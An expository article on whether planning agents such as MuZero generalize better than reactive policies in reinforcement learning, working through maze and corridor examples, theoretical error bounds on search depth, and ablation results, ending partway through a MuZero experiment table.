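# Planning agents and reactive policies in unfamiliar situations

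## What planning agents and reactive policies are, and what counts as a new situation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. In this field, a planning agent chooses each action by searching over predicted futures when it has to decide. A reactive policy is a learned function from observation to action that runs no explicit search when it acts. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero are planning agents. Most of the strongest Atari video-game agents of the 2010s were reactive policies.

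Many researchers expect planning agents to cope better than reactive policies with situations that were not in their training. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports a common view that agents need planning to generalize. The intuition is that an agent able to work out the consequences of its actions can handle a situation it has not met before. This is hard to test because "planning", "new situation" and "cope" each have several meanings, and the evidence differs between them.

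### The parts of an agent, in a small maze

The standard formal setting of the field is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. A maze of a dozen cells with one exit is a simple example. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the agent's position, the walls and the location of the exit. The actions are the four moves. The reward is 1 on the step that reaches the exit and 0 on every other step. If the agent sees only part of the state, such as the cells next to it, what it sees is called an observation.

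A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value of a state under that policy is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \,\middle|\, \pi, s_0 = s\right]$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a policy that heads straight for the exit, the cell beside the exit has a value of 1, the cell two steps away has 0.9, and the cell three steps away has 0.81. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so the agent trains a neural network to estimate these values, and that network is its value function. A world model is a function that predicts the result of an action, usually the next state and the reward. Programmers can supply it, as they do with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it from experience.

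Suppose the agent is at a fork, with the exit three steps to the east. A reactive policy trained on this maze outputs "east" because going east from this fork earned reward in training. A planning agent tries both branches in its world model and finds that the eastern one leads to the reward. Now suppose a new wall blocks the eastern passage. If the reactive policy has learned only that this fork means "east", it walks into the wall. The planning agent searches again and takes the other branch, provided its model predicts that the wall blocks movement. If the model has only memorized the old passage, it predicts a clear path and the planning agent hits the wall too. A reactive network trained on thousands of mazes may have learned to turn away from walls without any search, so the definitions alone don't determine which kind of agent handles the new wall better.

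### Planning while acting and planning while training

An agent can use a world model at two different times, in decision-time planning or in background planning. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define decision-time planning as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent unrolls the model forward from that state, computes local value estimates, and usually discards them after acting. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to keep improving a stored value function or policy across many states, without focusing on the current one. It can then choose an action with a single quick query. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes background planning as planning that does not immediately improve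 the agent's next decision.

Model-predictive control, a method with a long history in engineering, is the classic case of decision-time planning. In the maze, the agent might sample 100 random sequences of five moves (there are 4⁵ = 1,024 in all). It runs each through the world model and scores it by the predicted rewards, often adding a value estimate for the state where the sequence ends:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{k}\,\hat r_{k} + \gamma^{H}\,V(\hat s_{H})$$

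Here H is the length of the sequence and the hats mark predictions. The agent executes only the first move of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Replanning limits the damage from a faulty model because each search starts from a real observation. Errors can still grow within a search because each prediction after the first uses the previous one as input, a problem called compounding model error.

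Dreamer is an example of background planning. In *Dream to Control* (2019), the agent trains a world model that compresses observations into compact internal states and predicts how those states and the rewards unfold. Starting from states in its past experience, the agent simulates trajectories inside the model, with a policy network, the actor, choosing the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the end of each trajectory. Training adjusts the actor to increase the total predicted reward. The second version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), learned its behaviour entirely from simulated trajectories, running 2,500 in parallel on one graphics processor. The world model was held fixed while the actor and critic learned.

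When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it encodes what it observes and the actor outputs an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes inference for interacting with the environment from imagination inside the model. A trained Dreamer agent is therefore a reactive policy, although planning produced it.

This matters when the maze changes. Alver and Precup point out that a decision-time planner can improve on its trained policy during the test, while a background planner needs further interaction with the new task to improve. They add that the decision-time planner has this advantage only if its learned model can simulate at least a few steps of the new task. Hamrick and colleagues similarly describe the usual expectation that background planning is as brittle outside its training distribution as methods that use no model.

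### One decision by MuZero

MuZero plans at both times, and much of the evidence on planning and generalization comes from it or related agents. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero from three learned functions, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The representation function h turns the observations so far into an internal state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). The dynamics function g takes an internal state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. The prediction function f takes an internal state and returns a value estimate v and a probability for each action. These probabilities, called the policy prior, guide which actions the search tries first.

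A decision begins when h encodes the current observation. The resulting state becomes the root of a tree, and the agent runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that grows the tree one simulated path at a time and spends more simulations on promising branches. Every simulation starts at the root and descends by picking, at each node, the action with the highest score under the pUCT rule:

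$$a = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)\right]$$

Q(s,a) is the average return after action a in earlier simulations, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(s,a) is the policy prior, and N(s,a) is the number of visits so far. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 in searches of ordinary size. The first term raises the score of actions that have turned out well, while the second raises the score of actions with a high prior, by less as their visits accumulate.

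Some invented numbers for the fork show how the two terms trade off. After 16 visits, the search has tried east 15 times with an average return of 0.2, north once with a return of 0.5, and south not at all. The prior gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. East then scores about 0.48, north about 0.73 and south 0.05, so the next simulation goes north even though east has the highest prior. South's score would reach only about 0.36 even after 800 simulations, so if north still averaged 0.5, the search would never have tried south. A search can correct for a prior that is somewhat wrong, but it may never simulate an action to which the prior gives almost no weight.

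When the descent reaches an action that no earlier simulation has taken, the search expands the tree. It calls g once to obtain the reward and the new internal state, calls f once to obtain that state's prior and value, and adds the state as a node. Then it backs the result up. For a path that ended at depth l, the estimated return from depth k is

$$G^{k} = r_{k+1} + \gamma\, r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-k-1}\, r_{l} + \gamma^{\,l-k}\, v^{l}$$

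that is, the discounted rewards along the rest of the path plus the discounted value at its end. The search folds these estimates into the running averages Q along the path and raises the visit counts by one. In place of a simulated game played to its end, MuZero thus relies on its value function at the edge of the tree.

The number of simulations per decision is the search budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. Once the agent has spent the budget, it chooses an action according to the visit counts at the root:

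$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

With the temperature T at 1, visit counts of 40 and 10 give action probabilities of 80% and 20%. At T = 0.25, the lowest setting in the Atari training schedule, the first action's probability is more than 99%. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) distinguish the policy prior from this behaviour policy, which the search produces. Sampling actions from the prior without searching turns the same trained network into a reactive policy.

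### What MuZero's training fits

To train the network, the agent takes a stretch of real experience, encodes its first observation, and unrolls the dynamics function along the actions that it really took. The loss adds up the errors over K hypothetical steps, with K = 5 in the published experiments:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(r^{k},\,u_{t+k})+\ell_{\text{value}}(v^{k},\,z_{t+k})+\ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf p^{k},\,\pi_{t+k})\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

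The first term fits the predicted reward r to the actual reward u from the environment. The second fits the predicted value v to a target z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus a discounted value estimate from the search at the tenth step. The third term fits the policy prior **p** to π, the distribution of visits from the search at that moment in the real game. The last term penalizes large weights.

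Two features of this loss matter for new situations. First, it uses search results as training targets, so planning shapes the prior even if the agent later acts without search. Second, it doesn't require the model to reproduce the observation. The internal state needs to keep only what helps predict rewards, values and search policies, and the model learns this from action sequences that the agent took. The state may therefore omit a feature of the maze that never affected the old reward, such as a key in a corner.

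### Kinds of new situation

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe each environment in a family by its context, a setting that stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the environment except the available actions. In a maze generator, the context is the random seed. Training and testing use different sets of contexts, and the kind of novelty depends on how the sets differ.

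The mildest case is a new level from the training distribution. The usual protocol for Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels. A stricter test draws levels from a different distribution, for example mazes with wider corridors or twice as many cells. Kirk and colleagues distinguish interpolation, where each feature of the test level lies within the range seen in training, from extrapolation beyond that range. New combinations of features that appeared only separately in training fall between the two. Success on unseen layouts or appearances, with the same rules and the same kind of reward, is called procedural generalization.

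A new reward poses a different challenge, called task generalization. Suppose the agent knows every corridor, but the reward now comes from fetching the key. The part of its world model that predicts movement is still correct, but its old policy and value function direct it to the wrong place. A planning agent can in principle use the new reward in its search, but like a reactive policy, it needs some indication of what that reward is.

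The opposite happens when the dynamics change. If the floor becomes slippery and every move carries the agent two cells, the exit is worth as much as before, but the world model's predictions are now wrong. The more the agent searches with that model, the more it relies on false predictions.

A state can also be unfamiliar in an unchanged environment, because the agent's usual behaviour never leads there. An example is a dead end that an agent stopped entering early in training as it learned a maze. A reactive policy meets such a state after an odd start, a disturbance or a mistake. A planning agent can also reach one during search, just by simulating an unusual action, and its model and value function have had little training on such states. He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was less accurate the further a policy differed from the one that had gathered its training data.

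Researchers have tested some of these kinds more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state or layout and 29 the appearance, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varies the reward alone, and only one varies the dynamics alone. An unqualified claim that a method "generalizes" therefore most likely rests on tests with new layouts or appearances.

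### Three ways to keep score

A zero-shot test measures the agent's score in the new situation with no further training on it. *Explore-Go* (2024), which studies exploration as an aid to generalization, uses this test and excludes fine-tuning and adaptation. An agent may still search at decision time, because search doesn't change its weights or gather additional data from the test level. Search does use more computation per decision than a single pass through a network, so agents tested under the same conditions may use different amounts of computation.

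Speed of adaptation is how quickly the score recovers once the agent may learn in the new situation. It is separate from the zero-shot score, which is measured before any such learning, because an agent can fail completely on arrival and still recover within minutes. Alver and Precup measured both in gridworlds where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, and their decision-time planner did better than their background planner on each. They attribute the adaptation result to the background planner's outdated model, which kept generating experience that resembled the old tasks. Such experience can spoil the updates to the planner's value function. They attribute the zero-shot result to the decision-time planner's ability to improve on its trained policy through search. The environments were small. Simulated experience had also slowed the background planner on the training tasks,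 so part of its zero-shot deficit may come from weaker training.

The generalization gap is the training score minus the test score. An agent that scores 90 on the training mazes and 60 on new ones has a gap of 30. Another that scores 50 and 48 has a gap of only 2 but does worse on new mazes. Kirk and colleagues observe that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of about zero, and they recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test score. The gap is useful when an operator cares most that performance after deployment doesn't fall far below the training scores. If the test levels are easier than the training levels, the gap is misleading even for this purpose.

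### What "planning generalizes better" can mean

Agents can plan in training, when acting, in both, or in neither, as the following table sets out.

| Plans in training | Plans when acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A policy trained by trial and error without a world model |
| Yes | No | Dreamer; MuZero playing from its policy prior |
| No | Yes | Model-predictive control with a model fitted to recorded data |
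| Yes | Yes | MuZero with its search switched on |

"In training" covers two uses of search, which can supply the targets for the policy prior and choose the actions that gather the training data. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off separately in MuZero and found that search may help more in training than in acting. The table also leaves out networks that appear to deliberate without an explicit planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows for this possibility by adopting a definition of planning that requires no explicit world model.

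The claim that planning generalizes better can therefore mean several things. It may mean that planning during training produces a reactive policy that does better in new situations than one trained without planning, which an experimenter can test by comparing two agents that both act without search. It may mean that a given trained agent does better in new situations with search on than with it off, which an experimenter can test by running the same agent both ways. Or it may mean that a complete planning agent does better than a model-free agent with the same network and training set-up but no model or search. This last comparison is closest to the choice an engineer faces, but if the planning agent does better, the result doesn't show whether the model, the training targets or the search at test time was responsible.

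For each of these claims, the size of the benefit in familiar situations also matters. If search raises an agent's score from 70 to 75 on the training mazes and from 40 to 45 on new ones, the agent improves by 5 points on both, and the gap between them is still 30 points.

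## What theory predicts about search in unseen states

Whether search helps in an unfamiliar state depends on how wrong the agent's value function and world model are there, and on how far ahead it searches. A corridor of seven cells is an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A moved reward in a corridor

The cells lie in a line, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts in cell 3 and steps left or right, and the episode ends when it enters either end cell. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In training, entering cell 6 earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. An accurate value function for this task gives cells 1 to 5 the values 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. It gives both end cells 0 because no reward can follow them. A reactive policy trained on this task learns to go right.

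At test, an experimenter moves the reward to cell 0 and gives the planner the new reward function. The planner's model of movement is exact, but its value function is still the old one. The planner uses model-predictive control, scoring each sequence of H moves by its discounted rewards plus the discounted old value of its final cell.

| Search depth H | Best score, starting left | Best score, starting right | Move |
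|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 | Right |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 | Right |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Left |

At depth 1, stepping right leads to cell 4, whose old value of 0.90 is worth 0.81 after discounting. At depth 2, the best sequence ends in cell 5 and also scores 0.81. Neither search reaches cell 0, so the new reward doesn't affect the choice. At depth 3, moving left three times collects the new reward on the third step, for a score of 0.9² = 0.81. The best sequence that starts with a step right ends in cell 4 and scores 0.9³ × 0.90, or about 0.66.

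The reactive policy walks to cell 6 and earns nothing. The planners with depth 1 or 2 also earn nothing, but they never reach cell 6. They turn back at cell 5 because the search now finds no reward in cell 6, and the old values soon lead them to the right again. They move back and forth near the right-hand end indefinitely.

A search that tries every action sequence has only eight to try at depth 3. If the new reward were 20 steps away, it would have more than a million. MCTS could work with fewer simulations, but a policy prior learned on the old task would steer most of them to the right.

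Searching deeper does not help if the model is wrong about the crucial step. Suppose the model wrongly places a wall between cells 1 and 0, and the planner discards any sequence that runs into a wall. No plan can then include the only step that earns the reward, so the agent fails at every search depth, even though its model is right about all the other steps.

### How lookahead reduces the effect of value errors

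Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, prove a general result about planners with an exact model and a faulty value function. Let ε be the largest error of the value function in any state. A planner that looks H steps ahead then falls short of the best possible expected return by at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_H) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^{H}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

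With γ at 0.9, the limit is 18ε for one step of lookahead and about 1.07ε for ten.

The proof compares the planner's chosen sequence with the optimal one. The planner uses the same faulty values to score the end of both sequences, and discounting shrinks any error there to at most γᴴε. It may overrate the chosen sequence by that amount and underrate the optimal one by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2γᴴε over each block of H steps. Each later block is discounted by a further factor of γᴴ, and summing the series gives the bound. With γ = 0.9, the agent can lose 1.8ε on every step at H = 1, but only 0.70ε on every tenth step at H = 10.

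In the corridor, the old value function's largest error is 0.34, in cells 1 and 5. The bound at depth 1 is therefore about 6.2, although no policy can lose more than 1 in this task. The bound drops just below 1 only at depth 5, yet the planner that starts in cell 3 already acts perfectly at depth 3. Such bounds cover the worst environment and the worst pattern of errors, so they are better guides to how performance changes with depth than to how well a particular agent will do. However, Lowrey and colleagues cite a proof that, for one-step lookahead, some environments reach the worst-case limit of 18ε exactly.

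The 1.07ε figure is also conditional, because its proof compares H-step trajectories as if the agent carried out its whole plan before planning again. In standard model-predictive control, the agent applies the first action and discards the rest (Bertsekas, 2024, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*). *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) covers that case. It shows that when an agent plans H steps and takes only the first action, it chooses as if it looked one step ahead with an improved value function. The improvement consists of H − 1 backups, each of which replaces a state's value with the maximum over actions of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

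Every backup multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so ten-step planning is equivalent to one-step planning with an error of at most 0.9⁹ε, or 0.39ε. Substituting this into the one-step bound gives 2γᴴε/(1 − γ), about 7ε at H = 10. With replanning at every step, the guarantee therefore improves from 18ε to 7ε rather than to 1.07ε. The calculation assumes an exact model, so it leaves out the protection that replanning gives against model errors.

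Lowrey and colleagues also tested the effect in a physics simulator. They trained a value function while a simulated humanoid learned to stand up, and then enlarged the humanoid's head. The planner had an accurate model of the new body but kept the old value function. Longer planning horizons reduced the harm from this mismatch. In a separate test with the original body, they removed the rewards along the way, so the planner chose actions only by the value of the state 64 steps ahead. The humanoid still got up from the floor consistently, whereas acting greedily on the same value function gave poor results. In both tests the planner had an accurate model, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have.

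### How model errors limit the useful depth

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, extend the bound to a learned model. They measure model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. If this distance is at most ε_m everywhere and the value error is at most ε_v, the loss is at most

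$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{H}}\left[\,\epsilon_m\left(H\gamma^{H}V_{\max}+R_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}k\,\gamma^{k}\right)+\gamma^{H}\epsilon_v+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}\right]$$

Here R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and value, and ε_p accounts for the search failing to find the best sequence in its own model. The factor k appears because model errors compound. If each prediction can be off by ε_m, the predicted distribution of states after k steps can be off by kε_m.

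The next table gives the multiplier on each kind of error when γ is 0.9 and R_max and V_max are both 1. The columns for a whole plan follow from the bound of Sikchi and colleagues, who likewise assume no replanning within the H steps.

| Search depth H | Value error, whole plan executed | Value error, replanning every step | Model error, whole plan executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
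| 3 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 35 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 7.0 | 84 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 130 |

Deeper search makes the agent depend less on its values and more on its model. If the search itself is perfect and the value error is 0.34, as in the corridor, the bound is lowest at depth 10 with a model error of 0.01 and at depth 4 with a model error of 0.05. The bound exceeds 1 in both cases, so it guarantees nothing about the corridor itself, but it shows that the best depth gets shallower as the model gets worse.

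A reactive agent that picks the action with the highest learned value has no model error, because it doesn't predict the next state. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when errors in the value function outweigh errors in the model. *Look Before Leap* (2025) gives a similar condition for models that estimate their own uncertainty.

How fast model errors accumulate depends on the setting. For undiscounted tasks of fixed length H, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the resulting value error by H(H − 1)/2 times the error per step, which is 45 times for 10 steps and 190 times for 20. Part of this growth may come from the method of proof. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), a control theory paper, notes that earlier bounds generally get worse with longer horizons and fail for infinite ones. It derives a single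 bound on the effect of model error that holds for all horizons, although the earlier bounds can still be tighter for short ones.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a different reason to plan less far ahead. They study an agent that estimates a model from data and then follows the policy that is optimal in that model. The agent plans with a discount factor γ that may be lower than γ_eval, the one used to judge it. A lower γ shortens the planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the agent has n samples for each pair of state and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

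$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from the model's inaccuracy, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. S and A are the sets of states and actions, and Π_{R,γ} is the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition function, given the rewards. At γ = 0 this set normally contains a single policy, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. A far-sighted planner has more policies to choose from, so with little data it is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of errors in the model. Jiang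 and colleagues compare this to overfitting in supervised learning.

The bound is very loose. With γ_eval at 0.99 and γ at 0.5, the first term is 98 times the maximum reward, while the largest possible return is 100 times that reward. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and built models from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random behaviour. Although they judged the policies with a discount of 0.99, the best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment.

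These planners shortened their horizon by discounting and had no learned value function to estimate rewards beyond it. Jiang and colleagues varied search depth itself only in a test of UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a benchmark in which a robot samples rocks. The simulator was accurate, but the search could sample only a limited number of trajectories from it. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories grew from 5,000 to 100,000.

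An agent could also vary its planning depth from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trains an agent to estimate the accumulated model error around each state and to plan fewer steps ahead where that error is large. But the error estimate is also learned, so in unfamiliar states it may be wrong for the same reason as the model. Jiang and colleagues' method for choosing the discount has a similar limit, because it tests each candidate on held-out data, and data from the old environment can't show that the model fails in a new one.

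### Errors in states outside the data

The bounds of Lowrey and Sikchi use the largest error in any state, whereas training normally reduces the average error in the states that the agent visits. The corridor model with the false wall is wrong about only one step, but its largest error is 1, the maximum possible, so the bound is useless. If the false wall were next to cell 6 instead, the largest error would still be 1, but the depth-3 planner would reach the new reward.

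Sikchi and colleagues prove another version of the guarantee that uses the model's average error on its training data. This version also depends on how far the actions of optimal H-step plans differ from those of the policy that gathered the data, and on how far the states that the planner visits differ from the states in the data. They note that the trade-off between model and value error is meaningful only if the data cover good behaviour well and the planner stays close to them. An agent in an unseen state has by definition left its data, so the guarantee is weakest in the states this section considers. The problem seems to arise in practice too, since He and colleagues found that MuZero's model loses accuracy away from its training policy.

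None of these results determines whether the model or the value function will be further off in a new state. If the reward moves, the value function will be. Of the old values for the five cells between the corridor's ends, only the one for cell 3 is still correct, while the model of movement is as accurate as before. In a new layout, which is further off depends on what each network has learned. A model might learn a local rule, such as that a step changes the position by one unless a wall is in the way. That rule would carry over to any maze, whereas values depend on the entire route to the exit. A change in the dynamics can make both the model and the values inaccurate.

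### When the rules are simpler than the best policy

One theoretical reason to expect a planner with a model to do better than a reactive policy is that an environment's rules may be much simpler than optimal behaviour under them. Suppose the environment starts with a number x between 0 and 1, and on each move doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. At the start, an agent must bet on whether the number will be above or below one half after nine moves. The rule needs only two straight-line pieces, but the correct bet alternates across 1,024 equal intervals of the starting x. A planner that has the rule can apply it nine times to find the answer, whereas a reactive policy has to represent all 1,024 intervals in some form.

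Dong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal policy can be far more complex than the dynamics even when the state is a single number. In their construction, the dynamics have a constant number of pieces, but the number of pieces in the optimal policy is exponential in the effective horizon. The optimal value function is a fractal that is not differentiable anywhere. They also show that a polynomial-size neural network for either the policy or the action values achieves less than the optimal reward, and that learning the optimal action values with a network takes exponentially many samples.

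Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, use Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) to compare the complexity of an environment's rules, meaning its transitions and rewards, with that of its optimal action values. They identify a broad class of environments in which constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can represent the rules, but constant-depth circuits need exponential size to represent the optimal action values. They offer this as an explanation of why model-based methods usually learn from less data, though they say the rules are simpler only "in some cases".

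The argument makes several assumptions that can fail outside these constructions, the most basic being that the rules are simpler than the policy. A driver in heavy rain can steer by the lane markings, but a model that predicted every raindrop would be far more complicated. A policy can also be simple even when its value function is complex. In the original corridor, the values differ from cell to cell, but the policy is always to go right. An agent such as MuZero can avoid some irrelevant detail by predicting only rewards, values and search policies. But values and search policies depend on the long-run consequences that made the policy complicated, so predicting them moves the model away from the simple rules that the argument relies on.

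The network must also learn the simple rule. Many functions fit the same training data, so a network that can represent the right one may not find it. In the doubling example, the repeated doubling that makes the policy complicated also makes planning sensitive to small errors. An error of 0.001 in the starting value grows to 0.512 after nine doublings, so a planner with a slightly inaccurate reading of x may do no better than chance.

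Zhu and colleagues' result is also limited to circuits whose depth stays constant as the problem grows. A deeper network can carry out more steps in sequence, so one that doubled x once in each of nine layers could place the right bet in a single pass. Such a network would count as a reactive policy here because it runs no explicit search, although its layers would perform the same calculation as the planner.

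Finally, planning replaces a large network with a large computation. The doubling example has only one possible future to simulate. If the agent had two actions on each of the nine moves, an exhaustive search would have to try 512 sequences, and with 30 moves, about a billion. A practical search uses a learned prior and value function to reduce this number, but the argument gives a reason to think that these are hard for a network to represent.

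### What planning in a single model leaves out

So far the planner has had one model, right or wrong. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that an agent trained on a limited number of levels faces uncertainty that a single model can't represent. Even if the agent sees the complete state at every moment, its training doesn't determine which of many possible environments it is in, so the environment's identity acts as a hidden part of the state. A decision problem with hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this version the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

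In this problem, the agent should maximize its average return over all the environments M that remain plausible given its training data D:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The policy that does this may be optimal in none of the individual environments.

The corridor shows why. Suppose the reward is at one of the two ends and, given the agent's training, has a 60% probability of being in cell 6. A sign in cell 3 shows the correct side, but reading it takes one step. A planner with a single best-guess model assumes that the reward is in cell 6. In that model, walking right at once is worth 0.81 and reading the sign first is worth 0.73, so the planner ignores the sign. Its real expected return is 0.6 × 0.81, or 0.49. An agent that reads the sign first always reaches the reward, for a return of 0.73. Skipping the sign gives a higher expected return only if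 the agent is more than 90% sure of the side.

A deeper search in the best-guess model wouldn't change this choice, because the sign has no value in a model with no uncertainty. The planner would need to search over several possible environments and account for how each observation changes their probabilities, which is possible in principle but takes much more computation.

Reactive policies have the same problem. If a policy can recognize each training level and remember where its reward was, it gains nothing in training by reading the sign. In supervised learning, a classifier that has to give one answer can do no better than the most likely label. An agent acting over time can gather information, test a guess and change course, but standard training on a few levels doesn't reward these habits enough.

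Ghosh and colleagues' remedy is to train an ensemble of policies, which generalized significantly better than existing methods on Procgen. The gain therefore came from handling uncertainty better, not from searching at decision time. Planners can use ensembles too. For learning from recorded data, Sikchi and colleagues lower the score of plans on which an ensemble of models disagrees, which keeps the agent away from uncertain outcomes. Lowrey and colleagues do the opposite during exploration and raise the value of states on which an ensemble of value functions disagrees. Neither adjustment directly measures whether the agent can resolve its uncertainty before it commits itself, which is what matters in the sign example.

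### World models inside policies that reach many goals

The contrast between the two kinds of agent is also weaker because a reactive policy can contain a model of its environment even if no one built one into it. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a policy able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain such a model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and takes a goal as an input. The goals include sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one cell, then taking a certain action, then reaching another cell. For every goal in this class, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible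 chance. Under these conditions, someone who sees only which actions the policy chooses for each goal can recover approximate transition probabilities. The approximation improves as the goals get longer and δ gets smaller.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a certain move succeeds 80% of the time. The agent can aim either for at most k successes in ten tries or for more than k, and its first action reveals which it has chosen. A competent agent aims for more than k when k is 7 and for at most k when k is 8. This switch shows that the success rate is close to 80%, and longer sequences of tries give a more precise estimate. The observer can reconstruct the transition function by repeating this for other moves. Richens and colleagues add that, because the policy is a function of the network's internal activations, those activations must encode the model.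 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that don't see the full state.

The theorem does not cover the corridor policy that always goes right, because that policy serves only one goal and the corridor's ends allow no return. Nor does it cover most policies that researchers train on a single reward function. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that is optimal only for immediate, one-step goals need not contain a model of its environment. An agent needs the model to predict the consequences of long sequences of actions.

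The theorem assumes that a policy succeeds at all the goals in the class, so the lack of an explicit world model is no reason to expect a policy that meets the conditions to fail when its goal changes to another in the class. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to predict whether a policy trained on a few goals will succeed at others. It also doesn't imply that the policy searches with its implicit model, or that the model remains correct after the environment changes. After such a change, a policy that had encoded the old rules would be as badly informed as a planner that searched with them.

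## What search adds to a trained MuZero, and how far its learned model can be trusted

We can't tell from theory alone whether an agent's model or its value function will be less accurate in a new state, but experimenters can examine a trained MuZero by switching off its search, replacing its learned model with the true rules, or removing the policy prior that guides the search. Hamrick and colleagues made all three changes on a range of games and control tasks, and He and colleagues later measured the learned model's accuracy directly.

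### Switching search on and off

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a small maze game modelled on Ms. Pacman. In three physics-simulator tasks, the agent has to make a cheetah run, make a humanoid stand, or swing up and balance a two-link pendulum called Acrobot. The other two are Go on a 9×9 board and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The number of search simulations per move ranged from 10 in Minipacman to 150 in Go.

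The experiment compared five versions of the agent, which differed in whether they used search to set training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose them at test time. Scores run from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full MuZero on the same task.

| Version | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions at test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One step of lookahead | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7 |
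| Learn | Full search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5 |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

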